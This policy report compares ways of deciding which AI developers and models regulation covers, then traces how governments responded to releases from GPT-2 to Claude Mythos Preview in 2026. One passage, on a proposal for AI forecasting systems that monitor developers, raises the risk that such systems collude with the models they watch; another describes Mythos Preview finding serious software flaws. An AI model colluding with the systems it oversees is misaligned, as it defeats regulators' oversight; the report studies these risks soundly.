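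Far fewer models are known to have crossed these thresholds so far. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's public estimates (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The number above 10²⁶ would have to grow fifteenfold in just over two and a half years to reach the bottom of the forecast range.

The public count is almost certainly too low because it omits models whose developers disclose too little to support an estimate. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the count, reportedly used more than 100,000 chips for pretraining. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok. Those are the companies known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations,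 and the law may cover others.

### Objections to compute thresholds

The oldest objection is that small models can be dangerous too. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that a law aimed at the largest models could create "a false sense of security". Within weeks of the bill's passage, OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini beat many leading models at programming although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later. The problem grows as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that once required 10²⁶ operations requires only 10²⁵ after about two years.

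Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that new abilities still tend to appear first in large models, as the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview seem to have done. A threshold would then identify the first model with an ability, though it might miss later models that match it with less compute. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model directly. California has no such power, but its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the definitions. The legislature would still have to act, so California will respond more slowly to a small model with unexpected abilities.

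Distillation makes the problem worse because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and give it much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, in January 2025, New York lawmakers considered a separate test for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. They later dropped it. CSIS defends that choice, arguing that another technique could produce small, powerful models and that a rule naming only distillation would miss them. A Michigan bill would instead cover any model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models over the previous year.

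A more technical objection is that lawmakers first adopted compute thresholds when reinforcement learning and other post-training used only a tiny share of training compute. By mid-2025, observers put that share at 10 to 20%, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expected it to rise. California and New York have largely answered this objection by counting post-training toward the total, but neither statute addresses some harder cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. They ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat part of a run that crashed. They also ask what happens if a covered model helps invent a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Courts or agencies could settle each question, but the answers could differ between states, and a company near the threshold would have reason to choose the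 most favorable method of counting.

None of these fixes covers computation at answer time, including the use of many copies of a model at once, because it adds nothing to the training total. The European Act counts "cumulative" training compute, but Caputo doubts that the phrase covers computation at answer time. A compute threshold can still be useful for selecting models for closer examination, because pretraining affects how much a model gains from later methods, and a test of the model can include generous computation at answer time. However, the threshold misses any model that never reaches it. GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, may be one, since it is not among the three models that CSIS lists above 10²⁶. If it was below the threshold, SB 53 would not have required a transparency report for it, although OpenAI was already a covered developer.

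Secrecy about compute affects the enforcement of these laws more than their design. A regulator doesn't need the public to know a model's compute, but it needs the developer to count it honestly. California protects employees who report violations and penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk. New York will know which companies have registered, but the statement it requires lists owners and contacts, not compute. Officials can estimate the compute of a large training run from its chips and electricity use, but an estimate that is off by a factor of two can't show whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

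### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply to companies instead of models. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. They prefer a company's spending as a trigger because it changes more slowly than training methods and because legislators without technical training can understand it.

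Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than medicines. Regulators approve a drug as a product because it stays the same after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as an institution because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer may let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, and neither danger is a property of a particular model. A company could also create a danger by combining two models that are harmless separately, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker model that knows how to make a pathogen.

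Developer-based rules also don't have to define what counts as a new model. Companies update their models constantly, so a rule that applies to each release needs a threshold for how large a change must be to count. A covered developer could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new ability it has found, and report separately before any decision likely to produce a large gain in ability.

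Companies might try to escape a spending-based rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that corporate, labor and banking law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They have no good answer to the problem of small developers. If models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, a rule for the largest spenders would not be enough. They argue that the rule would still be necessary, because the leading companies would continue to create new kinds of risk.

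SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly follow this approach, since their main duties depend on revenue as well as compute. But a revenue threshold can miss new companies that a spending threshold would cover. A startup with $3 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's largest models and face only the lighter duties. A spending rule would cover the same companies before and after a capability jump, so the jump would not trigger the law. Officials would learn of the jump through supervision already in place, but the rule would not determine how they used that information.

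### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do. It is usually written as an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to put specified safeguards in place before releasing or further training a model that can do a certain dangerous thing. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon unless it has protections that determined users cannot easily bypass. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and others joined later. Several of these companies have published frameworks of this kind. The US executive order of June 2026 also uses a capability threshold, based on a classified test of cyber ability.

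Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, used compute to decide when to test for capability. The company promised to evaluate a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from post-training. It set the warning level in its tests so that a model should reach it with about one-sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous ability itself. Because this sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that stayed just below the warning level in one test should not have become dangerous before the next. If raw compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a fourfold increase takes less than seven months.

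The margin relied on ability rising smoothly with effective compute, and a sudden gain could have exceeded it. In October 2024 Anthropic moved to a fuller assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. It still counted a fourfold rise in effective compute as a sign of this, and also counted six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, relies mainly on risk reports every three to six months and on an updated discussion whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model. Effective compute went from being the main trigger to one consideration among others, while it was also becoming harder to calculate.

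Such revisions limit how much a forecaster can rely on a voluntary commitment, because the company that makes the promise also runs the test and can rewrite the rule. California's SB 53 makes rewriting it somewhat harder. A large developer must describe its capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them in a framework, and it can face a penalty for breaking that framework. But it may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

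Ball and Ramakrishnan raise another objection to laws that use capability thresholds to decide which developers are covered. Experts disagree about how to measure many dangerous abilities, and a developer that would face new duties if it found one has reason not to look. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by using compute and revenue instead, so a large developer has to look for dangerous abilities whether or not it expects to find any. The developer still chooses the capability thresholds, though, and could set them high or use weak tests.

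### Forecast risk as a trigger

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) argues that commitments tied to achieved capabilities may take effect too late, because a dangerous change can happen in an ability nobody measured. Abaluck proposes using forecasts of harm as the trigger. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models and give them read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned.

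The questions would be as precise as contracts on a betting market. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biological safeguards. The systems would estimate the chance that an incident to which the model substantially contributed kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029. If the forecast risk passed a set level, the company would have to pause frontier development while people carried out an extensive audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period, whereas most other triggers don't specify when restrictions end.

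Abaluck does not specify the right risk threshold, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. To stop the forecasting systems from colluding with the models they monitor, he would use several systems from different sources and hide their identities from the companies. The systems would run in secure environments and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

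Abaluck's evidence that AI can forecast well enough is encouraging but limited. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the best models of 2025 and 2026 did better than those of 2024 and about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than proven superforecasters. He therefore wants human forecasts alongside the automated ones until the systems match the superforecasters.

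However, a badly calibrated system would take a long time to detect because disasters are rare. The chance of a year without one is 90% if the true risk is 10%, and 99% if it is 1%. Abaluck would check the systems on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security failures. Success on these would be reassuring, but forecasters who predicted benchmark scores well in 2025 still misjudged hacking and biology. Abaluck also suggests that the regulator might combine several risks by using the largest, but with three independent risks of 5% each, the chance of at least one disaster is 14%.

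The scheme would also need an ordinary threshold, because Abaluck would apply it to companies above a certain level of compute or capability. The forecasts would therefore not cover a dangerous developer below that level either.

### False alarms, misses and warning time

An invented example shows how the two established kinds of trigger differ. Suppose developers release 50 models in a year, and four have a dangerous ability. A compute line covers 20 of the 50, including three of the dangerous ones. A capability test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, the results would be:

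| Trigger | False alarms | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line alone | 17 | 1 |
| Capability test of all 50 models | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Capability test of the 20 above the line | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The compute line raises many false alarms, which is tolerable if crossing it only means filing a report, but not if it means a ban. Testing every model is more accurate, but someone has to find and test them all, including those from small and foreign developers. Testing only the models above the line avoids most of that work and produces the fewest false alarms. It also misses the most models, because it misses any that either the compute line or the test would miss.

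Real capability tests may miss more than one dangerous model in ten, because a developer's staff may fail to draw out an ability that users later discover. Anderljung and Korinek give the example of GPT-3, which had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone found that it did better when asked to think step by step.

Compute thresholds give much earlier warning than capability thresholds. A developer can tell months in advance that a planned training run will exceed a compute threshold, but can test for a capability only once the model is at least partly trained. For Mythos Preview, testing from the first day of internal use would have given officials about six weeks' notice of the announcement.

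The laws now in force use only part of this advantage. Executive Order 14110 required notice of planned training, but no federal rule has replaced that requirement. The European Act comes closest, since its two-week deadline starts when a developer learns that a model will cross the threshold. California requires a report on a new model only by the time of release, though the regular summaries of internal use may reveal it sooner. New York's law will work similarly. An American official who relies on these state laws could therefore first hear of a larger model on the day it is released.

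## What governments did after earlier jumps, 2019 to 2025

None of these laws existed when the first large language models appeared, so governments had to decide after each release whether to act, and they usually did little. The exception was 2023, when ChatGPT's sudden popularity led to a temporary ban in Italy, US Senate hearings, a US executive order and stronger rules in the European Union's AI Act. But ChatGPT was not a large step in scale, and governments barely reacted to some larger ones.

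### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for releasing only a much smaller version to the public. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model on November 5, 2019 (*GPT-2 1.5B release*).

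By then, withholding the model no longer achieved much. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modeling replicated it in August.

OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, testified before two committees of the US House of Representatives that June, 119 and 132 days after the announcement. His invitations suggest that lawmakers had noticed the company, but GPT-2 was not their main concern. The first hearing, for which Clark (2019) submitted *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, was about deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio). The committee's chairman, Schiff (2019), began *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* with Russian hacking during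 the 2016 election. The Associated Press's *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) adds that a crudely altered video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi was still on people's minds. The second hearing, recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), covered the social and ethical effects of AI in general. Neither hearing led to a law on language models.

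GPT-3 followed on May 28, 2020, with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without further training. No government is known to have restricted, reviewed or investigated it within a year. Few officials would have had a chance to try it, because OpenAI offered it mainly to software developers through a waiting list.

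The first draft of the EU's AI Act is the clearest sign that GPT-3 had little political effect. The European Commission published the draft on April 21, 2021, 328 days after GPT-3 appeared, and it had no rules for models of that kind. Berkman Klein Center's *EU AI Act* (2023) calls the omission "a significant hole". The Commission had decided to regulate AI by its use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants and none for spam filters, and a model that could do both jobs did not fit that scheme.

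Specialists noticed the gap before the public did. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute (his organization) and others warned the Commission about it in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately, and France took up the idea in 2022. GPT-3 may have influenced these specialists, but Uuk does not credit it with any of these steps, which all came more than a year after its release.

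### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which used a version of GPT-3.5, on November 30, 2022. Developers could already pay OpenAI for access to similar models, but now anyone could talk to one for free. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which used roughly a hundred times GPT-3's pretraining compute.

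The two launches were only 104 days apart, so almost everything governments did that year could be a response to either:

| Government act | Date in 2023 | Days after ChatGPT | Days after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy restricts ChatGPT | March 30 | 120 | 16 |
| US Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive | May 16 | 167 | 63 |
| European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act | June 14 | 196 | 92 |
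| White House announces voluntary company commitments | July 21 | 233 | 129 |
| China's rules on generative AI services take effect | August 15 | 258 | 154 |
| President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | October 30 | 334 | 230 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 1 | 336 | 232 |
| Provisional deal on the AI Act | December 8 | 373 | 269 |

What officials said at the time gives a better idea of which launch mattered, and most of it points to ChatGPT.

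### Italy's ban

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, attribute the Garante's urgent investigation to months of media coverage and a data breach. The breach, on March 20, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026).

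In its order against ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. None of these complaints depended on the model being unusually capable, and the last concerned a weakness. The order came 16 days after GPT-4's release, but it concerned a service that had been running for four months.

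Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on April 12, set out what OpenAI had to change by April 30. The company also had until May 15 to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, 29 days after the March 30 order (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*).

An existing privacy law let Italy act ten days after the breach, but the penalty took much longer and did not last. The Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome annulled it on March 18, 2026, and Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that none of Europe's privacy penalties for generative AI have survived. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data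 Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### The Senate hearings

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing of May 16, 2023, by playing a recording that imitated his voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he expected people to look back on ChatGPT and GPT-4 as they do on the first cell phones. He said that his greatest fear was the loss of jobs, and that Congress had failed to act on social media in time and should not repeat the mistake.

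Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". A year earlier, GPT-3 had already been in use for almost two years, so Hawley was describing a change in public awareness. His particular worry was the integrity of elections, which his office put in the headline of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

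At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Durbin said the Senate's purpose was to slow things down. The law firm Pillsbury lists four senators, three Democrats and a Republican, who supported a new federal agency for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed how such an agency could license AI programs. The Senate Judiciary Committee held its fifth AI hearing of the year on July 25, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). Miller's *Transcript* (2023) lists two more Senate subcommittee hearings on AI on September 12, a day before the first of the Senate's AI "Insight Forums". Congress never created the agency or the licenses.

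### Executive Order 14110

The White House moved faster than Congress. Diamond, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, reports that aides showed President Biden the chatbot in early April 2023. They asked it to summarize a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, later told WIRED, in an interview that Ben's Bites republished, that the main thing to change in that period was the president's "sense of urgency". (WIRED dates the demonstration to March.)

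Diamond's account is the most direct evidence that a specific product changed government priorities. Diamond reports that ChatGPT's popularity turned AI from a marginal issue into one of the White House's main concerns, and that senior officials began to meet two or three times a week. An adviser to the government spoke of a "wake-up call". But the White House had done some of the groundwork earlier, publishing a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Several people also credited Jeff Zients, who became chief of staff in February 2023 and knew the technology industry well.

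In July 2023 seven leading companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and on October 30 Biden signed Executive Order 14110. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes several motives for the order. Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, which his deputy chief of staff said gave him "plenty more to worry about". He thought the government had been too slow to act on social media. Labor and civil rights groups, important allies of his party, also pressed him to address discrimination and harm to workers.

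Very little of this concerned GPT-4's size or test scores. Voice cloning and fake images came from other kinds of AI. *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare, 2023) presents the order as a response to growing public anxiety after the release of ChatGPT and similar programs. The part of the order that dealt most directly with capability set reporting duties for models trained with more compute than any used until then, so it did not cover GPT-4, as Anderljung and Korinek noted. ChatGPT had made the order politically possible, and officials used it partly to prepare for larger models.

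### The Bletchley summit

The summit at Bletchley Park in England began two days after Biden signed the order. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration. The signatories recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and were particularly concerned about cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation.

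The Bletchley summit was the event of 2023 most closely connected to AI capability, although its announcement named no model. It was also one of the weakest legally, because its declaration was not binding. The summit led to new institutions and more meetings. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and in a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister introduced a scientific report led by the researcher Yoshua Bengio.

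### General-purpose models in the AI Act

When ChatGPT appeared, the AI Act had already been moving through the EU's institutions for a year and a half. In late 2022 the member states agreed on a text with some tentative duties for providers of general-purpose AI. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill, said the following May that governments had still thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. "I think the reality has changed since the fall," he said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023).

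Parliament had not yet adopted its own version of the AI Act, so it could still make large changes. Its members postponed a committee vote planned for April 26, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* cited ChatGPT as a reason for the delay. Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* reported that Tudorache and his colleague Brando Benifei wanted to add duties missing from the Commission's draft. The Express Tribune reported that one of these was to disclose copyrighted material used in training.

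GPT-4 also had some influence, mostly through a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. On April 17, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were drafting the EU's AI Act signed a reply in which they agreed with parts of the letter and called for an international summit.

Parliament adopted separate rules for "foundation models" on June 14. Weatherbed's report for The Verge, *OpenAI lobbied EU AI Act artificial intelligence regulations*, cites documents showing that OpenAI had asked for softer wording before the vote and got some of what it wanted. One proposal under consideration would have classed all general-purpose systems as high-risk. Gstrein and colleagues write that France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the states that challenged Parliament's approach in the autumn. On December 8, after a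 36-hour session, negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter duties for the most capable ones.

Observers disagree about how much of this ChatGPT caused. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) holds that its rapid adoption caught policymakers "off-guard" and led to significant changes. Uuk says the problem was already well known and that ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore". MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* also notes that member states had debated general-purpose systems before ChatGPT. Uuk's employer helped shape the rules, so he has a reason to present them as foresight, but the dates support him, since both the bill and that debate began before ChatGPT. ChatGPT's main effect was to strengthen the rules, which was possible because Parliament was still working on its text.

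The new duties took much longer to have any effect. They first applied 976 days after ChatGPT's launch, on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could not impose fines for another year.

### Reasoning models, a veto and a repeal

The next large gain in ability coincided with a retreat from regulation. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and announced o3 on December 20. The gains came mainly from reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning, and there is no sign that pretraining had grown much. *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib, 2024) notes that o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o earlier that year. It also raises concerns about o1's much better results on questions about practical laboratory biology, and calls for immediate regulation.

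In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4's release. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. The legislature passed it in late August. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress, while Elon Musk and some leading AI researchers supported it.

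Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 17 days after the o1 preview. He objected that it ignored smaller models that could also be dangerous. o1-mini's performance supported that objection, though he did not cite it. A capability jump can weaken the case for a particular law by showing that it targets the wrong models. The lobbying gave Newsom a separate reason to veto the bill, but we can't tell from his public explanation how much it influenced him.

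The federal reversal resulted from an election. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, 448 days after Biden had signed it and 31 days after OpenAI announced o3. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, before either reasoning model was public, so the models can't have caused it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new order three days later effectively ended the safety-testing requirements. At a Senate hearing later that year, a speaker recalled that many had feared the Biden order would overregulate the industry, according to Rev's *Senate Commerce Hearing on AI Strategy*.

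In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### DeepSeek R1 and the rivalry with China

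DeepSeek released R1 the same day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price, and anyone could download it. OpenAI had already demonstrated these abilities, so R1 surprised people mostly because a Chinese company had made it so cheaply.

Several governments acted within weeks of R1's release. Italy's Garante ordered a block of DeepSeek's chatbot after ten days, again under privacy law, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices after 15 days for security reasons. These measures concerned data and foreign influence, and R1's reasoning ability mattered mainly because it made the products popular.

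In Washington, R1 became an argument for moving faster. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, and his administration released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 184 days after R1. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (Ghavi and Katsuki, 2025) summarizes the plan's aim as keeping a competitive edge over China.

### GPT-5 and the return of state laws

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. No government is known to have given it as a reason for acting.

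California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, 53 days after GPT-5's release and exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had introduced SB 53 in January, seven months before GPT-5. The new bill kept published safety plans but dropped the shutdown requirement and the mandatory audits. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious approval, endorsed it. The veto and the weaker text explain the signing better than any model released in between.

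On December 11, 2025, 126 days after GPT-5, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He complained that companies might need "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations*). The order followed a failed attempt to get the same result through Congress (Sterba, Kesslen and Savare, 2025, *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). The White House tried Congress again in March 2026 with a plan that "starts with keeping states out of it" (Kim, 2026, *The White House has a plan for AI regulation*). This struggle over who should regulate AI would probably have continued without GPT-5.

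### Do jumps cause regulation?

| Model | Step in scale | New ability | Government acts within a year (days after release or announcement) | Did officials give the model as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | More than 10 times the parameters | Coherent paragraphs | Two House hearings (119, 132) | Not as a main one |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 117 times the parameters | New tasks from a few examples | None known | No |
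| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Little or none | Conversation open to everyone | Italian ban (120), Senate hearing (167), Executive Order 14110 (334), Bletchley (336) | Often |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 100 times GPT-3's compute | High exam scores | The same acts, plus the AI Act deal (269) | Sometimes, alongside ChatGPT |
| o1 and o3, September and December 2024 | No known rise in pretraining | Long chains of reasoning | SB 1047 veto (17 after o1), order revoked (31 after o3) | No |
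| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Small budget | Reasoning at a low price | Italian block (10), Australian device ban (15) | Yes, for privacy and security |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Probably less compute than GPT-4.5 | Better coding | SB 53 (53), order against state laws (126) | No |

ChatGPT provoked more regulation than GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was the larger step in scale, which suggests that large steps in scale were not what caused regulation. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also made its models more useful between 2020 and 2022. Capability and attention are also hard to separate, since 100 million people would be unlikely to use a chatbot that wrote nonsense. But developers could already use models similar to ChatGPT's, and governments did not react until the public could use one too. Capability was probably necessary for the 2023 reaction, but mass use triggered it.

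The one-year window makes jumps look more influential than they were. Between ChatGPT's launch and the first anniversary of GPT-5's release, about 86% of days fall within a year of the release of at least one model in the table, so almost any AI policy from those years would count as following a jump, whatever its cause. Officials naming a model as a reason for a policy is better evidence, and they clearly did so only for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and DeepSeek's products. Even then, politicians may name a famous product to justify something they already wanted. The statements from 2023 are still fairly convincing, because a Republican senator, a liberal Romanian legislator and Biden's staff all described the same change.

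Elections did more than capability jumps to determine the direction of policy. AI was much more capable in January 2025 than in October 2023, yet federal rules became weaker because a different party had won. Elections also gave lawmakers something specific to fear, as in the 2019 hearing on deepfakes and Hawley's concerns in 2023.

Lobbying mostly affected what the rules contained. It softened the AI Act but didn't stop it, and SB 53 passed in a form that part of the industry could accept. Lobbying may have blocked one bill altogether, SB 1047. But in 2023 most of the leading companies asked for regulation, as Diamond notes, although they disagreed about what it should be.

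Rivalry with China has had no consistent effect on how governments respond. In 2023 Western governments invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China's own rules on generative AI took effect that year, before the US issued its executive order or the EU reached a deal on its AI Act. By 2025 Washington treated the same rivalry as a reason to free American developers from rules, while other governments restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

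How quickly a government acted depended largely on the powers it already had. Italy acted ten days after the data breach in 2023 and ten days after R1's release in 2025, because its privacy law was already in force. Biden's order came eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, and the European duties came more than two and a half years after it, even though the bill was already in progress. The Senate had no bill in progress and only held hearings.

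These cases are a poor guide to how governments respond when a developer withholds a model because it has already demonstrated a dangerous skill. No government faced that situation until 2026. The closest earlier case was GPT-2, which its developer withheld out of concern about misuse, though nobody had shown that it could do serious harm.

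## Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 executive order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, described the model's skill at breaking into software, and kept it from the general public. Eight weeks later, President Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order, signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most cyber-capable models before release. Mythos Preview largely explains when the order was signed, but explains much less about its terms.

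### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model only to organizations that could use it for defense. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They were to search their own systems and widely used open-source programs for flaws, and fix those flaws before attackers had models of similar ability.

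According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic published technical details only for flaws that developers had fixed.

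The company wanted to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

IAPS pointed out that Glasswing's known partners were mostly large technology companies. They did not include important defenders such as Siemens, Schneider Electric and other makers of the equipment that runs power grids and water plants, although Anthropic had not named every participant.

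### Briefings in April

Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the model before the public announcement, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). A draft blog post had also leaked through a website error. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft, in which Anthropic warned of coming models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

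About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI and Microsoft about the security of their models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes what may be the same call but dates it to April. It adds that Vance, who had championed deregulation, became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

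On April 7, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury and warned them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cites some people familiar with the meeting who said Powell's presence showed that the concern was for the financial system as a whole and was unrelated to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and defense officials had then declared it a "supply-chain risk" and begun to drop it as a supplier.

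Three days after the bank meeting, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, and Hassett may have been describing a choice the company had already made, in which case the restriction was voluntary and not yet a regulatory response.

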